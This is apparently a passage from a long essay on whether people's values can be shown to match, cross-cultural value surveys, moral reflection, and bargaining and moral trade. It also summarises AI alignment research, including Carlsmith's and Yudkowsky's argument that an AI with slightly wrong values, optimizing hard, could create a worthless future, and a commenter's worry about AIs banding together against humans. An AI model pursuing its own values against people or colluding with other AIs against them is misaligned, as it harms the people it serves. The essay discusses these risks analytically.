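Some of this was probably noise, since people get tired and distracted. But some participants seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues think an AI should follow genuine changes in moral judgment and ignore lapses of attention, but it can't tell them apart from a record of choices alone. Someone who changes their answer on one pair in ten would fail a test that required an exact match with their own answers from the week before. An exact match is therefore too strict a standard for people, whether or not anyone could prove one.

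### What researchers have proved

There are proofs that one agent's values match another's, but they rest on strong assumptions. Brown and colleagues prove that a short list of questions can certify exact alignment between a robot and a human if four things are true:

- The robot always does whatever is best by its own values.
- The robot's values and the human's are both weighted sums of the same known features, such as how many squares of each colour a route crosses.
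- The tester knows the human's weights.
- The robot truthfully answers questions about its weights, how much it values different situations, or which of two routes it prefers.

To build the test, the tester finds the situations where the human's values make one action better than another, and writes each as a condition on the robot's weights. If the robot's weights meet every condition, every plan that is best for the robot is also best for the human. In one example, a robot crosses an island made of coloured squares. The human's values give 50 points for the green goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square, which is water. Two questions are enough to certify any robot on this island: whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

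The tester could prove more if they could build any environment and see the robot's whole plan for it. Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully built environments can then certify the robot, to within a chosen tolerance, for every environment that has the same possible situations and in which the human has the same values. Even complete knowledge of Ruth's behaviour proved nothing in the salad example, but Brown and colleagues assume the robot is rational, so it can't be a backward cake lover.

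They also tried their method in a driving simulator. With a simulated human whose values they had written themselves, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot, a test they built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Real people may not have a fixed set of weights.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much agents would have to tell each other to agree. N agents with different information and starting beliefs exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree to within ε if, on every objective, the scores any two of them expect differ by at most ε. They must reach this agreement with high probability.

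Nayebi proves that in the hardest cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the tolerance. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. No method of reaching agreement can get below this minimum in every case, however clever the agents are and however much computing power they have. Ordinary cases may be easier, and Nayebi also proves that ideal reasoners can always reach agreement, even from different starting beliefs.

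For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's guarantees are much weaker. In one example, two agents with the same starting beliefs discuss a single objective with loose tolerances, and the guaranteed upper limit is more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That limit is for one particular procedure, so two real people might need far fewer.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends that people agree on a short list of objectives instead. But the agents in the framework all use the same scoring function for each objective and differ only about what score to expect, so they disagree about facts, not values. Maya and Tom could share information until they made the same forecast of Lena's exam results at each school, and still not care equally about the results. Nayebi's bound shows that people with identical values might need a long conversation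 before they recommended the same school, but not how hard it would be to find out whether their values were identical.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The numbered argument is sound, but by itself it shows only that claims about values, like all other claims about the world, can't be proved. Nobody can prove that a vaccine will work on the next patient, or that Ruth is conscious. The lack of a proof is no better a reason to stop talking about shared values than to stop talking about most of medicine.

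But Armstrong and Mindermann explain why values are harder to establish than most facts. A physicist can't prove that gravity won't reverse next Tuesday, but has reason to prefer a law with no exception for Tuesday because it is simpler. Maya can't use simplicity in this way to infer that Ruth wants salad, so she needs some other assumption.

It would help a great deal to make the modest assumption that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by acting at random. Maya has some reason to believe this, because when she wants cake she tends to end up with some, and Ruth's brain is built much like hers. This assumption rules out the backward cake lover, but not the idea that Ruth values whatever she does and so never makes mistakes. On that account, the shoppers really did come to value chocolate differently after thinking about their social security numbers. To reject that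 idea, Maya also has to assume that some influences on a choice are errors. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither comes from the record of Ruth's choices. Once Maya accepts them, she can weigh the evidence about Ruth's values much as she would evidence about anything else.

Approximate agreement is usually enough if the choices are familiar, the stakes are modest and someone can correct a mistake. If Maya let Ruth choose a school and the choice turned out badly, Lena could move the following year. Approximate agreement is much less reassuring when nobody can reverse the decision, or when a powerful machine pursues the values as hard as it can. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight error in a reward can lead to severe misalignment when a machine optimizes that hard.

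### Could a computer check?

Engineers can read a machine's program, which might make a machine easier to check than a person, and several recent papers examine whether a computer could do the checking. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs are aligned and others aren't, so there can't be a universal alignment checker.

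But engineers can write a single program in a way that lets them prove things about it, without having to check every possible program. Melo and colleagues suggest roughly this approach: building alignment into an AI's design and guaranteeing that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this isn't enough for a machine that can rewrite itself. A computer can in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the check might take impossibly long. But no general method can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. An engineer could instead allow only changes that come with a proof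 of safety, but Gumbau Mezquita regards any such restriction as sacrificing the system's generality, quick checking or an exact guarantee.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes related work by Agarwal (2026) on deciding whether a system is aligned on every possible input. For simple neural networks, which pass information in one direction only, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system for an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann points out that these are worst-case results, and that some restricted systems may be easy to check.

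These theorems don't make it any harder to compare Maya with Ruth. They limit what a checker could do even with a complete copy of the program, and nobody has a copy of Ruth's program. The result about finite observations does apply to people. Ten years of lunches and school runs cover a limited range of situations, so they can't prove that the sisters would agree in every situation.

### What would settle the matter

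Without assumptions, no further observation of the sisters could prove that their values match. A conditional claim could still be proved or refuted, such as "if people choose in this way, Maya and Ruth agree to within half a point about schools for Lena."

To test a claim like this, researchers would have to fix the range of situations and the tolerance in advance. Großmann similarly argues that if people decide what they intended an AI to do only after they see the result, they can describe almost any harm as "unintended", and nobody can test whether the system was misaligned. The researchers would also have to put the sisters in varied situations, as with the two canteens, and repeat some questions to see how often each sister disagreed with herself.

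The hardest part would be justifying the model of how people get from values to choices. Two models might predict the sisters' choices equally well but imply different things about whether the sisters' values match. If so, watching them in the café on more Fridays wouldn't show which model is right. Researchers would need evidence about how people plan when there is little doubt about what they want, such as when drivers are trying not to crash.

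## How far people's values agree, and whether reflection would bring them closer

Psychologists usually assume, without trying to prove it, that most people know roughly what they care about and will say so when asked. They then compare thousands of answers. If that assumption is right, people around the world agree quite closely about which values matter most, and much less about sex, family and obedience. It is harder to tell whether they would agree more if they thought for longer, or whether they would still agree if they had far more power to get what they want.

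### What people say they value

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared surveys from 63 countries. People rated several dozen values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. Schwartz and Bardi sorted the values into ten types and averaged the ratings. On average, adults in 13 countries rated benevolence highest, which covers honesty, loyalty and helpfulness, especially towards people one is close to. Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and universalism (which includes equality and social justice) tied for second. Power, which includes wealth, came last, just below tradition.

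These adults only roughly represented their countries. The Chinese sample was Shanghai factory workers, and the South African sample was employed white people in one town. But about 14,000 schoolteachers and 19,000 students, each group from more than 50 countries, ranked values in almost the same order.

Schwartz and Bardi also measured how closely each country's ratings correlated with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.92 across the 13 adult samples, with Chile lowest at 0.80. African samples matched less well, at 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Black Africans in these samples, like students in Fiji and the Philippines, rated conformity above every other type of value and gave little weight to self-direction. Some of these answers were unreliable,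 perhaps because many people find it odd to rate abstract ideas on a numerical scale, but the same order appeared in African samples with more reliable answers.

People may praise honesty because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings on this questionnaire are related in the expected ways to how people vote, what work they choose and whether they cooperate. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) combined three datasets that measured values in different ways and covered about 169,000 people in total. They also found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Only conformity varied in a way that suggested each culture had its own shared view of it.

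Averages leave out how widely people's answers spread, so Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared the full distribution of answers that 86,272 people in 60 countries gave to the World Values Survey. If you plot two groups' answers as curves on the same chart, the overlap is the share of the area under one curve that also lies under the other. Across 22 topics, including values, moral attitudes and trust, men and women overlapped by 97% on average. Groups that differed in age, income or education overlapped by 96%, religious denominations by 91% and countries by 84%.

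Miller, the psychologist who imagined the household robot, thinks people underestimate how much values differ. Hanel and colleagues found that people can also overestimate the differences. When volunteers saw bar charts of two groups that overlapped by 80%, they estimated the similarity at 65% on average. A difference between groups that psychologists would call large still leaves an overlap of 69%.

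But two groups can overlap almost completely even if their members disagree. Suppose half the people in each of two towns put tradition first and the other half put it last. The towns have the same average and overlap completely, yet two people picked at random will disagree half the time. Correlations between countries have the same problem. Both findings are good evidence that nationality is a poor guide to what someone values, but much weaker evidence that Maya and Tom agree.

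### What people everywhere call good

The philosopher David Hume thought that people in all nations admired qualities such as justice, courage and friendship, but John Locke thought that almost every moral rule was scorned by some society. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested these views against anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from every part of the world. They looked for seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

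They went through 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 moral judgements of these kinds of behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other passages about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

The result is impressive, but the method made favourable judgements easy to find, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The records also had gaps, and on average Curry and colleagues found evidence for between four and five of the seven kinds of cooperation in each society. They found the least evidence for fair division, and the coders also disagreed most about what to count there.

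A society can approve of all seven values and still have to decide which matters more. Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in which these values conflicted, half of them about choosing between family and group. Shared values can also set people against each other. Curry and colleagues' examples of helping one's group include going to war to defend it, so two neighbouring tribes might both hold this value and fight because of it, much as Francis I and Charles V fought because both wanted Milan.

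### Where the answers come apart

Countries differ most on sexual morality. Hanel and colleagues used a ten-point scale of how justifiable people found things such as abortion and homosexuality. The average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, and responses from the two countries that differed most overlapped by only 6%. The next widest gap was over domestic violence, between Rwanda and Sweden, but even the average Rwandan rated it closer to unjustifiable than to justifiable.

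Some of these gaps are growing. The World Values Survey covered about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and the countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. They diverged most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread between countries in attitudes to homosexuality more than doubled. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%.

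Values have diverged across the world, although people once expected countries to come to share them as they grew richer. Canada and Hong Kong, for example, gained similar amounts of wealth per person between 2000 and 2020, but Canadians came to care less about teaching children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong came to care more. The global divergence has slowed, however, and the values of countries in the same region have become more alike.

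*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of behaviour, reports that such rules have loosened but still vary from one society to another. Societies can become less alike even while all of them grow more permissive, if some relax their rules faster than others.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) studied choices that, unlike rating a value such as honesty, require people to give something up. Visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. The possible victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were crossing the road illegally. More than two million people made 39.6 million decisions. They strongly preferred saving people to saving pets, more lives to fewer, and the young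 to the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. Men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors differed in how strong these preferences were, but no group reversed any of them.

The strength of these preferences also varied by region. Visitors from a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Visitors from Latin America had a stronger preference for saving the young, but cared less about putting people before pets. The regions differ in the same way as Maya and her sister Ruth. Two people may both want to save the young and to save the many, and still disagree about whether the car should hit one child or three pensioners.

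These visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They were also told exactly who would die, which a real car couldn't predict with certainty. Their quick clicks may not reflect considered judgements. In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, although sparing younger people was one of the strongest preferences on the website.

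All these answers mix values with beliefs and circumstances. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors were used to seeing people break rules, so they may not have valued order or human life any differently. A survey also can't usually show whether people value something for its own sake. If Maya rates health at 7, she may want to be healthy only so that she can work and look after Lena.

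### Would people still agree if they had more power?

Suppose Asha thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having, while Ben thinks what matters is people getting what they want. The table gives invented scores for five things they could do for the world.

| Option | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the roads | 3 | 4 |
| Cure a common disease | 8 | 8 |
| Put everyone into a permanent bliss in which they want nothing | 100 | −20 |
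| Give everyone joyless projects that always succeed | −5 | 100 |

Asha and Ben rank the first three options in the same order, so if only those are possible, they vote together every time. A psychologist who asked them about roads and diseases would conclude that they had the same values. Once they can also choose either of the last two, each one's favourite is the other's least favourite.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar contrast in the Forethought essay to explain why present agreement may not last. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different aims all want more of them. Once people have as much health and wealth as they can use, they will have to decide what they wanted these things for.

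Carlsmith develops this thought in *An even deeper atheism*, starting from Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with almost human values could still create a worthless future. For example, a machine that understood everything people like except variety might have them repeat one perfect experience forever. Slightly wrong values may lead to the same choices as the right ones among familiar options. But a machine that searches a vast number of unfamiliar options for the best one by its own values may choose something that, by the right values, is no better than a random arrangement of matter.

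This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content for people to live in perfect simulations, or to repeat the best possible moment forever. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than the machine that wants only paperclips. Agreeing on a general theory isn't enough either. Two people might both want to fill the universe with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of the best kind, and each might think the other's universe nearly worthless. People who mostly want good things for themselves and their families would conflict much sooner.

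Carlsmith does not accept the bleakest version of this conclusion. If any difference in values were disastrous, Maya couldn't trust even herself with such power next year, because she might read a book or fall in love and come to care about slightly different things. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would use absolute power far better than a paperclip machine would, and also points out that the argument doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before they imply wildly different ideal futures.

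Small errors in values may not usually be disastrous. Katja Grace compares values to faces. A face with no nose looks badly wrong, but computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. People's values might likewise differ without lacking anything essential.

So the argument weakens the survey evidence more than it shows that people's values conflict. Agreement about roads and diseases shows little about what Asha and Ben would do with a galaxy, and so does the fact that their values are not identical. Carlsmith concludes that much of the danger lies in giving anyone total control. People already live together without identical values, partly because nobody is powerful enough to remake the world to suit themselves.

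### Would more thought bring people together?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people agree now partly because they have done so little moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If each step is in a random direction, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps typically leaves them ten times as far apart.

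Social pressure also makes people's values seem more alike than they would be without it. Mormon leaders had long endorsed polygamy, but the American government pressed them hard to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their values may really have changed, but reflection was not the main reason.

Optimists often point to the spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery as signs that people's moral views improve and converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations. Liberal countries may have happened to win the major wars, liberal values may have suited industrial economies, or countries may have adopted liberal values to make trade and peace easier. None of these explanations would give people a reason to keep converging in very different conditions. The growing gap between countries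 over obedience and personal freedom also weakens the optimists' case.

Better advice might help less than it seems. A very capable AI could correct people's factual mistakes and point out contradictions in their reasoning. But politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ordinary people might do the same, or ignore the advice. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected, as in an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, that after countless years of reflection they would no longer put their partner's interests above a stranger's.

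MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard for convergence, in which most people with power would come to agree, in detail, on what makes the future go well, and would then act on it. They believe only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so even small disagreements could make the future much worse than it could have been. Maya and Tom could agree about every school in the county and still not come close to meeting this standard.

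### What lasting disagreement shows about moral facts

Reflection is more likely to bring people's values closer together if there is a right answer for them to find. Moral realists think there is, because they believe some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this, and many of them point to how much people disagree. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that differences between moral codes are better explained by people's different ways of life than by most people seeing the moral facts badly. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.

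Realists can reply that disagreement doesn't normally show that there is nothing to be right about. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, even though the question had a right answer. Moral disputes might last because people lack facts, reason badly or stand to gain from one of the answers. Disagreement would count against realism only if it remained when none of these explanations applied.

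A clear case of moral disagreement that would survive reflection is hard to find. In the 1990s, the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent American employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North, but not when the applicant's crime was stealing cars. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, who write about moral disagreement, think a dispute like this could survive full information, since neither side seems to be missing a fact. But the two sides may hold different beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass, and the experiment didn't test whether longer reflection would change the employers' responses.

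If people have barely begun to reflect on their values, how much they agree now is poor evidence of whether they would agree in the end. That weakens Mackie's argument from present disagreement as well as the optimists' argument from present agreement.

Even if there are moral facts, people's values might not converge on them. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence could fail in either case. If moral beliefs do motivate people, some will avoid learning what morality requires, as they might avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, everyone could accept the same moral truth without changing how they act.

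If there are no moral facts, nothing outside people's own attitudes requires them to reach the same moral views. When they reflect, they have to decide how much to trust their first reactions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to let an argument move them from their present views. Careful people who decide these things differently could reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. But they might still reach similar ones, because human beings have similar bodies and brains, and most grow up in families. Aliens or machines might reach others.

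### Reasons for optimism

Much moral disagreement is really about facts, as MacAskill and Moorhouse accept. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different effects on vulnerable patients. But better predictions wouldn't settle a dispute like Maya and Tom's, because their priorities differ too.

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay offers a different reason not to worry about living among people with other values. If that alone were dangerous, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power with fewer people. More people also means more trade and inventions.

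The comparison is a good objection to the idea that different values are harmful in themselves, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's argument, because almost none of those 8 billion people can impose their values on the rest. The commenter acknowledges that the answer might change if the newcomers were warlike, or if they were AIs that banded together against humans.

People's wants may also have limits. A second house usually adds less to someone's life than the first, and a twentieth adds hardly anything. If most selfish wants are limited in this way, very rich people could satisfy their own and give nearly everything else to causes they thought good. People would then have less to fight over, even if their values never became the same.

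Some wants, however, can never be fully satisfied. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or might always want to own more galaxies than a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about much richer people in the future, but it doesn't suggest that people automatically become more generous as they get richer. Even generous people may disagree about which causes deserve the money. Carlsmith regards the idea that selfish wants will eventually be satisfied as convenient and unproven, and asks why an AI's values couldn't have limits too if people's can.

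### What evidence would help

Researchers could learn more by tracking how a disagreement changes as people reflect. If reflection is like a random walk, the gap between two people should tend to grow. If something pulls them towards the same answer, the gap should shrink. For example, if each round of discussion and thought removed a tenth of the remaining gap, about a tenth of the original disagreement would be left after 22 rounds. Researchers can't distinguish these patterns with a single survey, but they might be able to by surveying the same people over several years.

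A useful study would start with people who disagree strongly, such as Dutch and Pakistani volunteers with opposing views of divorce. Researchers would ask them separately what effects they thought divorce had and how much they cared about each one. Everyone would then get the same evidence and the best arguments on both sides, but in an order that varied from person to person. If people's factual beliefs converged but their priorities did not, the remaining disagreement would be about values. If their conclusions depended on which argument they heard first, that would suggest that reflection does not lead to a single conclusion.

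The researchers would also have to rule out conformity. People who talk to each other for a month may come to agree because they want to get along. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from groups that had never met and had started from different views. Researchers could also collect answers privately and repeat their questions, since Keswani and colleagues found that people often change their minds about the same pair of kidney patients. They could then check whether the volunteers later acted on their new views.

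Moral philosophers have spent far more time on these questions than most people, and they are still divided among the traditions that Parfit tried to unite. This is some evidence that reflection would not easily bring people's values closer, although philosophers also have career incentives to disagree with each other.

Carlsmith's extreme cases are the hardest to study. Researchers can ask Asha and Ben whether they would prefer a universe of permanent bliss or one of endless successful projects, but neither has ever faced such a choice, so their answers may not reliably predict what they would do if they had the power to create either universe.

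## What bargaining and trade achieve between people who want different things

Maya and Tom had only one thing to decide. When people have several, they can often do better than meeting in the middle, because each can give way on what matters less to them. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a cottage and an orchard from their father. The cottage is worth 8 to Ann, who spent her summers there, and 3 to Ben. The orchard is worth 2 to Ann and 7 to Ben, who wants to make cider. If they can't agree, lawyers' fees will use up the estate and both will get 0.

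| Deal | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share both equally | 5 | 5 |
| Ann takes the cottage, Ben the orchard | 8 | 7 |
| Ann takes the orchard, Ben the cottage | 2 | 3 |
| Ann takes everything | 10 | 0 |
| Ben takes everything | 0 | 10 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Giving Ann the cottage and Ben the orchard is better for both of them than sharing both equally, even though equal shares look fair. Ann gains 3 points and Ben gains 2, without either changing their mind. Both gain only because they want different things. If Ben also valued the cottage at 8 and the orchard at 2, their points would add up to 10 however they divided the estate, so Ben would lose whatever Ann gained.

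### Two ways to divide the gains

Like the swap, some other deals can't be changed to make both siblings happier. Ann could keep the cottage and ask for a few rows of apple trees, or Ben could take the orchard and ask for some weeks at the cottage. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal, and choosing the deal with the highest product. Sharing equally gives 5 × 5 = 25, and the swap gives 8 × 7 = 56. No other division gives a higher product, so Nash's solution is the swap.

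Nash started from four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only this rule meets all of them:

- **Efficiency.** No other possible deal is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
- **Symmetry.** If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- **Independence of scale.** Putting one person's numbers on a different scale makes no difference to the deal.
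- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some deals become impossible but the chosen one is still possible, it remains the choice.

The siblings' case shows how the proof works. The third condition allows us to divide Ann's numbers by 8 and Ben's by 7, so that the swap is worth 1 to each of them. On these new scales, no deal gives them more than 2 points in total. If they could share 2 points in any way they liked, their positions would be identical, and the first two conditions would require 1 point each. The siblings' real options are only some of these, but they include the swap, so by the fourth condition it is still the right choice.

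Because of the third condition, Nash's product rule, unlike the sum rule, does not require comparing one person's utility with another's. Some economists would extend Nash's rule to a whole population, which raises further problems.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth condition in 1975. In their solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Ann and Ben could each have hoped for 10, but the swap gives Ann 80% of that and Ben 70%. To even this out, Ann would give Ben a share s of the cottage, chosen so that 8 − 8s = 7 + 3s. That makes s one eleventh, or nearly five weeks a year, and leaves each of them with about 7.3.

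The two solutions differ over whether the deals Ann and Ben don't make should affect the one they do. Suppose a tax rule makes any deal worth more than 8 to Ben impossible. Nash's solution still gives Ann 8 and Ben 7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's changes to about 8.1 for Ann and 6.5 for Ben, because the most Ben could get has fallen. Defenders of Nash's solution find it odd that Ben loses anything, since he was never going to get more than 8.

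But Nash's rule can also produce odd results. Suppose the siblings first think of only three deals: everything for Ann, everything for Ben, and one worth 7.3 to each. They could also draw lots between these. Nash's solution is the even deal. Then they notice that they could swap, and Nash's solution becomes 8 for Ann and 7 for Ben. Ben gets less because the siblings discovered another option. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with one that rules this out. Under their condition, Ben should not end up with less if new options only increase what he could get for any given result for Ann.

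I expect most siblings would be happy with either solution, and the choice between them matters less than noticing the swap. Ann loses 0.7 points and Ben gains 0.3 when they move from one solution to the other, whereas noticing the swap gained Ann 3 points and Ben 2.

### Trading across a moral divide

Ann and Ben want things for themselves, but people can also trade over what they think is right. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farms treat animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it.

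Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations would cancel out. Both like the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

The deal can still work if the two donors disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two campaign donations together to help their side as much as $500 given to it alone. Sending $2,000 to Oxfam is still better if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

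A deal may be possible even when a moral conflict seems to leave no room for one. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working on the same project one Sunday, although each would slightly prefer working alone to helping with the other's project. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or one could help the other in return for a donation to a charity of the helper's choice.

People make few of these trades, and Ord thinks the main reason is a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal, though the friends could check on each other or each put down a deposit they would lose by cheating. Victoria would find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. Paul may not know either, and no contract can settle it. People who judge every act by its consequences make worse partners than people who think it is wrong to break a promise, because they may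 see no reason to keep a promise once they have got what they wanted.

People have made a few attempts to organise moral trade on a larger scale. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped thousands of people find partners to swap votes with. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that honest swaps without payment were legal. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge planned to pair equal donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether the plan was legal.

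A deal that pleases both traders may still look bad to everyone else. Ord accepts this but expects that harm to outsiders would rarely outweigh the benefits if people with many different moral views took part.

### Why similar values can leave less to trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse see much larger opportunities for trade in the distant future. In the Forethought essay, they imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary society, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take our own galaxy and the minority could take all the others. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority has little use for other galaxies and the minority would give up only one.

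People whose values are closer may have less to offer each other. Carlsmith worries about groups who want to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of bliss. Suppose two such groups each control half the galaxies. If each thinks the other's kind of bliss is 95% as good as its own, each gets 97.5% of the best result it could imagine, and the disagreement hardly matters. If each thinks the other's kind is worthless, each gets only 50%. They can't improve on that by trading, because both want every galaxy and neither has anything else the other wants.

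So similarity is harmful only when the two groups want the same resource, always want more of it, and see almost no value in what the other would do with it. Ann and Ben are not in this position, since neither wants more than one cottage and one orchard.

### How well people bargain

Ann and Ben gain from their swap only if they notice that it is possible. If Ann assumes that Ben wants the same things she does, she may offer him half of each property and think this generous. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on a similar mistake, in which people often failed to notice that they wanted the same result and settled for one that both liked less. Suppose Ann and Ben would both like to sell their father's car now, but each assumes the other wants to keep it. They might agree to sell it in six months, which neither wants.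 Some people in the experiments settled for a worse result even when they knew that their interests were compatible.

Professionals also miss deals that would benefit both sides. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, analysed about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers, banks and rental companies. When the bidding stops below the seller's secret minimum price, the highest bidder and the seller can haggle. Larsen used the bids to estimate how much the cars were worth to buyers, and sellers' responses to the auction price to estimate upper and lower limits on how much the cars were worth to sellers.

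About 35% of the negotiations failed. Some had to fail because the seller valued the car more than the buyer did. But in more than half of the failures, the buyer valued it more, so some price would have suited both. The traders lost between 12% and 23% of what they could have gained.

Ordinary buyers and sellers often fail to agree too. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, which covers more than 25 million eBay listings, reports that a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Most of the others ended in a later agreement or none. People preferred to split the difference between the last two offers, which existing theories of bargaining don't explain. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) found that 37% of negotiations for the median product in another set of eBay data ended without a deal. In many of those, there may have been no price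 that suited both sides, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often people missed deals that would have benefited them both.

Talking seems to help people reach a deal. In May 2016, eBay Germany began to let desktop users, but not phone users, attach messages to their offers. Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two groups in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (2023) and estimated that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among those who sent them because of the change. People started writing messages at once, but the benefit took longer to appear.

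These studies are about price, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so they give little evidence of how often people like Ann and Ben find a swap. But they show that people who disagree about a price, and care nothing for each other, still capture most of the available gains.

### Why private information costs deals

Some good deals fail because people have a reason to hide what they want. Ann might pretend to love the orchard so that Ben will give up more for it, and Ben might pretend to love the cottage. If both are convincing, they may end up sharing everything equally.

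The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining can fail even when a trade would benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what a piano is worth to them, and either might value it more. If both are free to walk away and nobody else will put money into the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the piano more than the seller does.

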